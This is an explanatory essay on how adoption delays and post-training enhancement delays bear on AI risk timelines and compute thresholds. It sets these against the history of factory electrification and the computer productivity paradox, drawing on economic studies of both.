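# Deployment Lags and Latent Capability in AI Risk Timelines and Compute Thresholds

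## Two delays between training a model and feeling its effects

An AI model has little effect on the world when its training ends. People first have to find out what it can do, and then enough of them have to use it. The length of these two delays matters for predicting when AI might cause serious harm and for deciding at what point in a model's life the law should require its developer to take precautions.

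The *adoption delay* is the time between a capability becoming available and people using it widely enough to have a given effect. Electricity and computers, for example, took decades to affect productivity. The *enhancement delay* is the time between the end of a model's initial training and the discovery of a technique that brings out a given capability. It can be as short as a few weeks. Tests at the end of training will miss abilities that a model gains later, so people who consider only the adoption delay may overestimate how much time societies have to prepare for advanced AI.

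### How developers train a model and improve it afterwards

The models are general-purpose, so a single one can translate a letter, write a computer program or answer a chemistry question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then refines the model. A developer might train it further on X-ray images, or reward it for correct answers to mathematics problems.

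Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about twelve days on 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second without pause, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly four months. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some laws place duties on developers whose models exceed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

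A *post-training enhancement* is any technique that improves what a model can do after its initial training. The term covers both the post-training stage and what outsiders do with the finished product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives some very simple examples, such as adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, or connecting the model to a calculator or a search engine. Other enhancements are agent software, also called scaffolding, which lets a model plan, use tools and work through a task in many steps.

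Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed a range of ways to enhance a trained model and found that the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. One example is Toolformer, a small language model whose developers taught it to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. The original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and the tool-use training about 10^19, less than a thousandth as much. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues calculate a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does.

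Performance also depends on *inference compute*, the computation a model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube", while one that first wrote out several candidates and checked each against the clues used more computation and answered correctly. A user who pays for more inference compute may therefore get a more capable system from the same weights.

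### One imagined model from training to wide use

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its language model, M, can find serious security flaws in large programs without human help. The dates in this example are invented.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pre-training ends. M fails the developer's test for finding flaws. |
| 2 | Post-training ends. M follows instructions well and still fails the test. |
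| 3 | The company's staff start to use M for their own programming. |
| 5 | The company releases M to the public. |
| 8 | An outside programmer writes agent software with which M can run a program, read the error messages and try again. M now finds serious flaws. |
| 10 | A few security specialists use the combination, and so does a criminal, who breaks into a hospital's network. |
| 60 | Most software companies have made it part of how they check their code. |

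The enhancement delay for this capability runs from month 0 to month 8. M's weights have not changed since month 2, and the programmer added everything new from outside the model. Until month 8, finding flaws was a *latent capability*, something a trained model could do with techniques that are available or soon will be, but that nobody has yet shown it doing. M will have many other capabilities, each with its own enhancement delay. The delay is zero for those M showed in the developer's first tests.

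The adoption delay starts in month 8, and its length depends on the effect. It lasts more than four years for safer software across the industry, which arrives in month 60, and two months for the break-in at the hospital.

Real models have shown a sudden improvement similar to M's, though on a simpler task. Bengio and colleagues report that language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

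### Why a useful invention can take years to spread

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, and *innovation* is the development of products that use them. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the broader social process through which its use spreads. A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms start using the tool.

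M's agent software doesn't quite fit this scheme. It looks like a product, and therefore like innovation, but it also gave M an ability the model had not shown at the end of its training. Product work can uncover a model's capabilities as well as make them usable.

A company can release a product online worldwide in an afternoon. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people still need time to change how they work and to learn what the product gets wrong. Firms and public institutions may need longer than individuals, particularly where errors have serious consequences.

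A *general-purpose technology* is one that people can use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), using the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. The electric motor, for instance, could drive a tram, a loom or a refrigerator; engineers kept making it smaller and cheaper; and manufacturers designed new machines around it.

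A new technology seldom pays off without *complementary investment*, meaning spending on buildings, software, skills and reorganisation. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, include new processes, business models and human capital among these investments, and note that national accounts measure them poorly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their factories around it, some forty years after the first central power stations. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model today has to connect it to patient records, train its doctors to interpret the output and decide who is responsible for mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often take another three to five years to come into widespread use, because regulators must approve them, clinics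 must integrate them and physicians must be trained.

### Three meanings of "deployment lag"

The phrase "deployment lag" can refer to the adoption delay, to the interval before a company releases a model that already works, or to a delay that someone imposes deliberately. These delays have different causes and can differ in length by a factor of a hundred.

Companies usually use their newest models internally before selling them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). For GPT-5, the only interval on record is the three weeks an outside evaluator had access to it, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Pistillo observes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that some models may never leave the company.

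A model can do damage before its public release. Delaney and colleagues point out that employees may use versions without the usual safety filters, and that internal models often have access to sensitive systems such as the company's code and training infrastructure. A forecast of harm that starts at public release will start too late to cover these risks.

The purpose of a deliberate delay is usually to keep a capability from attackers while defenders prepare. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so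 that they could find and fix such flaws before attackers found them.

This case shows all three kinds of lag. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), so the pre-release interval was six weeks. The deliberate delay for the general public lasted another nine weeks. It ended on 9 June, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), when the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. The adoption delay is the longest. Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that defending the world's computer infrastructure might take years.

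Whether a deliberate delay helps depends on whom it delays. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders find a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Both can wait for a rival's release or develop their own, for instance, and attackers can also steal one. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so about 1.05 years for an attacker and 1.43 for a defender. After a year of withholding, an attacker would have about a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender about 50%, so the restriction would have held back defenders more.

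This result depends on assumed rates and reverses if the opposite rates are assumed. Commey also cautions that it doesn't imply the developer should publish the model, since publication would give the capability to opportunists who couldn't otherwise get it. Early access for selected defenders, as in Project Glasswing, gives them a head start only if they finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

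### Time to prepare, and dangers that a test can miss

Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the adoption delay. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so fast progress in the laboratory need not mean fast change outside it, and they expect the largest effects to take decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also presents the opposing view that much more capable systems could adapt to the organisations that use them and remove the obstacles to their own deployment, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly AI is adopted.

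The enhancement delay is a problem whichever of them is right. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available, and even then to treat the result as a lower bound, since later techniques may raise it. They also propose what they call a safety buffer, or *safety margin*, in which precautions begin at a level of capability below the one thought dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements. A *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a law or policy imposes duties on a model's developer, doesn't account for later enhancements either, since they leave training compute unchanged. M's, for example, was the same in month 8 as in month 2.

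A long adoption delay gives hospitals, regulators and software companies more time to adjust to a capability they know about. A long enhancement delay does not help them adjust, because nobody knows about the capability yet, and the model spreads in the meantime. M had been on the market for three months before anyone saw it find a serious flaw. If the programmer had written the agent software in month 1, the developer could have tested M with it and held back the release. After a release, the developer's options depend on how it distributed the model. It can restrict a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

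Timing is difficult for lawmakers. Bengio and colleagues write that rules written for rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may prove too weak. The right timing may differ from one harm to another, since jobs won't be lost across an industry until many firms have reorganised, but a break-in like the one at the hospital needs only one capable user.

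## How electricity took forty years to transform factories

Thomas Edison began to sell electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. But American factories as a whole did not become much more productive until the 1920s, because rebuilding a factory around electric power took money and knowledge that few owners had at first. In *Computer And Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David (1989) used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity.

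### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. In most, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these to shorter shafts and then to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The overhead shafts and belts ran from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

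The first factory owners to electrify put a motor where the steam engine had been and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. Electric wires let the mill use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the weavers worked under the same belts as before.

With *group drive*, owners divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large example, in the early 1890s. Its 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet each. A manager could now stop one department and leave the others running. Group drive also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward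 for belts and line shafts.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but this saving alone gave factories little reason to convert. According to Devine, fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so saving a quarter of it lowered total cost by less than 1%.

*Unit drive* gave every machine its own motor. This often took five to seven times the total motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. A motor that drove a group only had to meet the average load, since the machines seldom all worked hardest at the same moment. But unit drive let the owner remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the plant without doubling back. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been. Walls and roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so it became practical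 to build light, single-storey factories laid out along the flow of production.

Some manufacturers saw early on that these benefits mattered more than saving coal. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output at a number of firms had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the firms' own estimates, presented at meetings of engineers, and satisfied customers were probably the most likely to report. Even so, some factories were evidently benefiting from electricity about two decades before the national figures changed.

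### The surge of the 1920s

Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These shares count all motors, including those that only turned old line shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used group drive and which used unit drive, so Devine relies on indirect evidence, such as debates in engineering journals and the design of machine tools. This evidence suggests that unit drive, which made the most of electric motors, became the usual arrangement only after the First World War.

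David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compare this with the growth of *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The break is easy to see in the underlying quantities, which Devine takes from the economist John Kendrick.

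| Change in US manufacturing | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +41% | +64% |
| Hours worked | +25% | −5% |
| Capital | +71% | +8% |

Manufacturers raised output faster in the 1920s than in the earlier decade, with fewer hours of work and only a little more capital. In the earlier decade, they had produced more mainly by hiring more people and buying much more equipment.

Productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing industry groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger compares broad growth of this kind to yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, and scattered growth with unrelated causes to mushrooms. Since growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, David and Wright searched for causes that affected nearly all manufacturers at once. They settled on electrification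 and a sharp rise in the cost of labour.

### Why factory owners waited

David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the fact that many owners already had a steam-driven plant that worked. Suppose an old factory makes a chair for $10 in wages, wood and coal. A new electric factory would make it for $8, but the owner would also have to recover $3 a chair for the building and motors. The owner keeps the old factory, because $10 is less than $11. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way. If a new steam-driven factory added $2 a chair for the building and equipment, each chair would cost $12, so the newcomer would choose electricity at $11.

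Electricity companies found this difference among their customers. They had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings than with firms that already had their own generators. Some old plants lasted a long time, and a shoe factory in Maine still used electric motors to turn line shafts in 1962.

Partial conversion could leave a factory owner worse off for a while. Adding motors to the existing shafts and belts gave the owner more capital to pay for but changed little else about the factory. Capital rose relative to output in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, and in 12 of them in the following decade. In the 1920s, when firms could build fully electric plants, capital fell relative to output in 15 of the 17.

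Electricity was also expensive at first. In 1891 it was usually the cheaper choice for a workshop that needed little power, but a large plant did better with a large steam engine. Most firms that installed motors before 1910 generated their own current. Two inventions then favoured large central power stations: alternating current, which could travel long distances economically, and the steam turbine, which cost less per unit of power the larger it was. Utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Small manufacturers benefited especially, since many could not afford a power plant and had been renting space in large buildings that supplied power through a turning shaft.

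A big turbine is profitable only if the company can sell its output over a wide area, and regulation by town and city governments, which controlled the early utilities, made that difficult. Political changes later freed the companies from most of this local control and put them under state regulators instead, and investors financed holding companies that ran whole regional networks. David and Wright count these changes, along with the engineering, among the reasons electricity became cheap when it did.

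Engineers also had to work out how to design a good electric factory. During the 1890s most of them advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines. Toolmakers built their machines for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan argued that machine tools needed a complete redesign around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described this redesign as a trend. Cheap, simple alternating-current motors could not easily change speed, so they suited factories better once those factories had moved to specialised machines that worked within a narrow range of speeds. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, recommended group drive for many purposes and thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the details of a plant.

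Owners and managers also needed help. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free, because a firm that simply plugged in motors might see no gain. David (2000) argues more generally in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a general-purpose technology needs complementary investment, new regulations and new habits of mind, and that all of this typically takes decades to put in place. People also spend money on approaches that fail, which can hold down productivity in the meantime.

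The obstacles reinforced one another, so it makes little sense to divide the forty years among them. Utilities could not use a large turbine's full capacity until factories bought more electricity, and many factories would not convert until the price fell. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes for customers who still drove their machines with belts.

### Dearer labour and the comparison with Britain

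In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year arrived in the United States, most of them from Europe. The First World War cut off this supply of labour, and Congress restricted immigration in the early 1920s. After 1920, industrial workers earned 50 to 70% more per hour, after adjusting for inflation, than they had ten years before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

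David and Wright found that the industries with the fastest growth in output per worker also tended to have fast growth in output per unit of capital. If firms had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, the first would have risen and the second would have fallen. They conclude that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. An electric plant with a fast flow of materials was vulnerable to disruption, which made reliable, experienced workers more valuable. Separate motors let workers specialise and use more of their own judgement.

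British manufacturers went through something similar later and on a smaller scale. Their total factor productivity grew by 0.6% a year before 1914 and by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Capital fell relative to output in every British manufacturing group, as it did in nearly all the American ones. Britain started with many small local electricity companies. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. Yet by the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. A country that adopts a mature technology can copy what works and avoid the pioneers' mistakes, so it may face a shorter delay than the leading country did.

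Electrification alone clearly did not guarantee growth of 5% a year. Expensive labour did not guarantee it either, since real hourly wages also jumped in Britain between 1913 and 1924. David and Wright point to differences in management and schooling. American firms had long experience of paying high wages and organising work accordingly. They could also recruit from a growing number of high-school graduates, whom they valued more for their ability to follow instructions and learn new routines than for specific skills. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them. This account is plausible, but British industry in the 1920s also suffered from lost export markets and an overvalued pound, and comparing two countries cannot separate all these influences.

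### How much of the surge electricity can claim

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) tried to estimate electricity's contribution in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They first recalculated productivity growth for 38 sectors of the American economy, adjusting for a better-educated workforce. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938, so an hour of work had become a more valuable input. This adjustment leaves less growth to attribute to technology.

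They then compared manufacturing industries and found that in the 1920s productivity accelerated more where firms had installed more electric motor capacity per hour of labour, though the effect was smaller than David had estimated with a similar method. Across the whole economy, it was worth 0.16 percentage points a year. Productivity growth within the electrical industries added another 0.07, making a total of 0.23 points, or about 14% of overall growth of 1.63% a year.

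Manufacturing supplied roughly three quarters of the 1.63%, or about 1.2 points. Even if electricity's whole 0.23 points came from manufacturing, it would explain only around a fifth of the growth there. Bakker and colleagues give most of the credit to the broader American system of innovation, including its skilled workforce, its research and the competition that drove inefficient firms out of business.

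This estimate could well be too low. Comparing industries captures only the gains that varied with motor capacity, so the method would miss much of the benefit if cheap power helped all industries about equally, or if a firm gained more from a new layout than from the horsepower it installed. Bakker and colleagues themselves urge caution, since economists have no agreed way to measure such effects. Even with better data, a gain that required a motor, a new building and a trained workforce together could not be divided among them, because removing any one would lose most of it. The evidence supports electricity as a necessary part of the new factories, but not the popular story that electricity by itself produced the boom.

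More detailed data also casts doubt on whether the benefits were slow at all. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, studied individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. But well-run firms may have electrified sooner, and they might have pulled ahead anyway. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, get around this problem with data on industries in each American county from 1890 to 1940. Energy-intensive industries near early hydroelectric plants had the most to gain from electric power, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their managers. Labour productivity in these industries rose quickly and stayed higher, and investment and organisational changes also followed soon after electrification.

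These findings are compatible with a productivity surge forty years after Edison's first sales, because national statistics average productivity across thousands of factories. Suppose the first firms to adopt unit drive make 5% of an industry's output, and each becomes 25% more productive within a year. The industry's average rises by 1.25%. Spread over a decade, that is barely more than 0.1% a year, too little to notice among ordinary booms and slumps. If firms making another half of the output convert during the next decade and gain just as much, the average grows by about 1.2% a year, even though each firm gets its gain within a year of converting. On this reading, much of the delay came before owners converted or rebuilt their factories, and comparatively little came from waiting for results afterwards.

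The productivity statistics therefore don't show when a factory first used electricity successfully. The forty-year figure is relevant to effects that depend on average practice, such as higher national income, but it is a poor guide to effects that need only one successful user, such as the hospital break-in in the example of model M.

David and Wright were wary of extending the comparison even to computers, whose early spread closely resembled that of electric motors. They thought the history could show that it was too soon in the 1990s to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge in productivity was bound to follow, or when, because that depended on decisions firms and governments had yet to make.

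## Computers and the hidden cost of reorganisation

David was interested in a puzzle about computers that had become famous in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had a generation earlier. Economists call this the *Solow paradox*.

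The slowdown began before the personal computer. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) found that growth in output per hour of work had started to fall more than a decade before Intel produced its first microprocessor in 1971, and the microprocessor did not reverse the decline. Growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. According to *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), total factor productivity outside the computer-making industries added 0.5 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to 1995, and 1.1 points a year from 1996 to 2000.

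The recovery lasted about ten years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.6% a year between 1995 and 2004 but by only 0.4% between 2005 and 2017. After 2004, 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a similar slowdown. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. A delay like the one for electricity could account for the weak start and the good decade that followed, but it does not explain the later slowdown as easily.

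### Computers spread more slowly than electric motors

Jovanovic and Rousseau compare the two technologies from the point when each had reached about 1% in the typical industry. They measure electricity by its share of the horsepower in manufacturing, and computers by the share of computer equipment and software in all the capital that firms own.

| | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached about 1% in the typical industry | 1894 | 1971 |
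| Adoption stopped accelerating | About 1905 | About 1997 |
| Adoption levelled off | About 1929 | Still rising in 2001 |
| Spread across industries | Fairly even | Very uneven |

By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5% of the capital in six of the 62 industries studied, while some others bought few computers until after 1985. Households adopted the personal computer about as fast as earlier households had adopted electricity. Nearly 70% of American homes had electric power by 1929, 35 years after the starting date of 1894.

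This is surprising, because the price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had. Jovanovic and Rousseau don't know why computers spread more slowly, but they suggest that the falling price may have been a reason to wait. Suppose a computer costs $10,000, its price falls by 20% a year, and a firm would gain $1,500 a year from using it. The firm saves $2,000 by waiting a year and another $1,600 by waiting a second year, so it buys in the third year, at $6,400. If the price fell by 5% a year, the firm would save only $500 by waiting and would buy at once. Jovanovic and Rousseau think the main obstacle for households was probably learning to use the machine, whereas the obstacle to electricity had been the cost of running wires to remote farms.

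The comparison is rough. Motors could completely replace steam engines, so electricity's share of horsepower could approach 100%, but computers will never make up most of a firm's capital, which includes its buildings and vehicles. The dates when adoption sped up or levelled off are therefore more informative than the shares themselves.

Jovanovic and Rousseau thought the two eras were similar enough that they expected faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon disagreed, arguing that computers did not measure up to electricity. The slowdown after 2004 fits Gordon's view better.

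### What steam, electricity and computers added to growth

Crafts asked whether economists had expected too much of computers. He used *growth accounting*, which estimates how much of a country's growth comes from each source. The contribution of a type of equipment is the growth rate of its stock multiplied by its share of national income. Between 1974 and 1990, the stock of computer hardware in the United States grew by 28.8% a year. But hardware's share of national income was only about 1%, so it added 0.29 percentage points to annual growth.

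Crafts then added the productivity gains in the industries that made the equipment or supplied the power. For electricity, he also included *spillovers*, the gains that users made beyond the return on the equipment, such as those from a better factory layout.

| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
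| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computers, software and communications equipment, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

James Watt improved the steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing measurable to British growth for the next sixty years. Water power remained cheaper for most users, and farming and most services hardly used steam at all. After 1830, steam's contribution came mostly from railways. Computers were already adding more to growth before 1990 than steam had at its peak, and at least as much as electricity had over its first three decades.

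Crafts concludes that the Solow paradox came largely from unrealistic expectations, since any new technology starts as a tiny part of the economy. He found no sign of spillovers from computers before 1995, whereas spillovers supplied about 0.7 of the 0.98 percentage points that electricity added to growth in the 1920s.

These estimates have large margins of error. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, but nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts calculates that without this adjustment the contribution of computers before 1995 would be almost 0.2 points lower, which would leave it close to electricity's. The economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, using a broader definition of income, put the contribution of computers at only 0.32 points for 1973 to 1990.

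The figure for electricity in the 1920s is probably too high, because it relies on David and Wright's estimate of spillovers. Crafts later found, with Bakker and Woltjer, that spillovers were 0.16 points rather than 0.7, which would reduce electricity's total for the 1920s to about 0.4. The lower total supports Crafts's argument that computers had not done badly by historical standards, but it doesn't explain why the firms that bought them took so long to become more productive.

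### How makers and users wait for each other

A better chip gives a hearing aid manufacturer more reason to design a new model. Better hearing aids increase demand for chips, which gives the chip maker more reason to develop the next one. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this relationship *innovational complementarity*. Progress in a general-purpose technology raises the return on its users' research, and that research raises the return on improving the technology.

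Such a relationship can speed up progress on both sides or hold both back. Suppose each company has to spend $5 million on research. Each will earn $8 million if the other also invests, but only $2 million if the other doesn't. If both invest, each makes a profit of $3 million, but a company that invests alone loses $3 million, so neither wants to move first. Toolmakers and factory owners were in much the same position in the early years of electric drive.

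An agreement to invest at the same time would not solve the whole problem. The chip maker earns only part of what a better chip is worth to its customers, so it spends less on research than would be best for both sides together. The hearing-aid company likewise ignores the benefit its own research brings to the chip maker. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that if the two sides only buy and sell at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late". Uncertainty makes this worse because a company that can't predict what next year's chips will do has trouble designing a product around them.

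*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models how this affects a whole economy. Each new general-purpose technology prompts firms to develop the inputs that go with it, such as specialised machines and components. During this first phase, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up only when enough of these inputs exist. Their *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996) has industries adopt the technology one after another, and the economy goes through the same two phases several times before growth becomes sustained. A disappointing decade in the middle of the process is therefore possible in theory, but this is far from showing that the slowdown after 2004 was one.

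### Why official figures can be too low and later too high

Part of the slow first phase may be a measurement error. Statisticians record a firm's computer purchase as an investment, but they mostly record the months its staff spend developing and learning new procedures as wages, with no new asset. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that this can make productivity look too low at first and too high later, a pattern they call the *productivity J-curve*.

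A hypothetical mail-order company has 100 employees, each of whom can produce one unit of output a year. The company decides to take orders online. For two years, ten employees redesign jobs, retrain their colleagues and teach customers to use the website, while the other 90 carry on as before. In year 3 the new system is ready, the ten return to ordinary work, and all 100 employees together produce 104 units.

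| Year | Ordinary output | Uncounted work on the new system | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity is ordinary output divided by the number of employees. It falls by 10% in year 1, although the employees work as effectively as before, because a tenth of them are building a system that doesn't appear in the accounts. In year 3 it is 4% too high. The extra four units are the return on the 20 units of work that went into the system, but nobody counts the system as an input. With the system counted, the company uses inputs worth 104 to produce 104 units.

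In this example the company only earns back its costs. Real companies usually hope to earn more, and if they did, true productivity would rise as well. The fall in ordinary output is also real, since customers receive fewer goods in years 1 and 2.

The same error can arise for a whole economy. Statisticians calculate productivity growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. If the uncounted investment equals a fraction *u* of counted output, omitting it understates output growth by *u* times the growth of that investment.

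Statisticians also omit the stock of useful skills and procedures that firms have built up through past investment. This makes the growth of inputs too low by *u* times the growth of the stock. The weight is *u* again because all output is somebody's income. Wages are already in the accounts, so the income that corresponds to the uncounted output must belong to the owners of capital. Taking the two omissions together gives the equation:

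measured productivity growth − true productivity growth = *u* × (growth of the uncounted stock − growth of uncounted investment)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate *u* by multiplying counted investment in the new technology, as a share of output, by the uncounted dollars firms spend for each counted dollar. If firms spend 2% of output on computers, and another $5 on reorganisation for every $1 that goes to computers, *u* is 10%.

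Early on, investment grows faster than the stock. If investment grows by 20% a year and the stock by 12%, the error is 10% × (12% − 20%), or −0.8 percentage points, and true productivity growth of 2% is measured as 1.2%. If investment grows by 4% and the stock by 9% later, once firms have finished most of the reorganisation, the error is +0.5 points and the same 2% is measured as 2.5%. When the two grow at the same rate, the error in growth disappears, even if firms are still spending heavily on reorganisation.

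### How large the hidden investment was

Since nobody records this spending directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock prices. If investors value a firm at $5 million more when it owns another $1 million of computers, the other $4 million may be the value of the training and procedures that go with them. In 2002, Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang estimated that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of stock-market value. The standard error was $4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about $4 to $20.

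This method works only if investors judge firms correctly. A share price also reflects a firm's market power and investors' optimism in years such as 1999. Firms may also buy more computers because they are already successful, which would make the computers look more valuable than they are.

In the published version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level, after including the uncounted investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. Presenting the work at a workshop in November 2022, Syverson judged that the first half of the hardware curve was over but was less sure about software. Investment in hardware had slowed, while firms were still increasing their spending on software and, presumably, on the reorganisation that went with it.

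Research and development also involves a lot of uncounted investment, but firms have spent steadily on it for decades, so the stock and the new investment grow at similar rates. In their 2018 first draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no net error from this source. Hidden spending produces a J-curve only if it is large and grows much faster or much more slowly than the stock it adds to.

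Correcting for the J-curve doesn't remove the slowdown after 2004. Firms were already making large uncounted investments in the 1990s, so the correction raises productivity growth before 2004 as well as after. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged this in the same draft, and pointed out that the correction could explain more of the slowdown if firms had begun to spend more on reorganisation per dollar of computers. Gordon's explanation, that recent inventions are less powerful than earlier ones, also remains possible.

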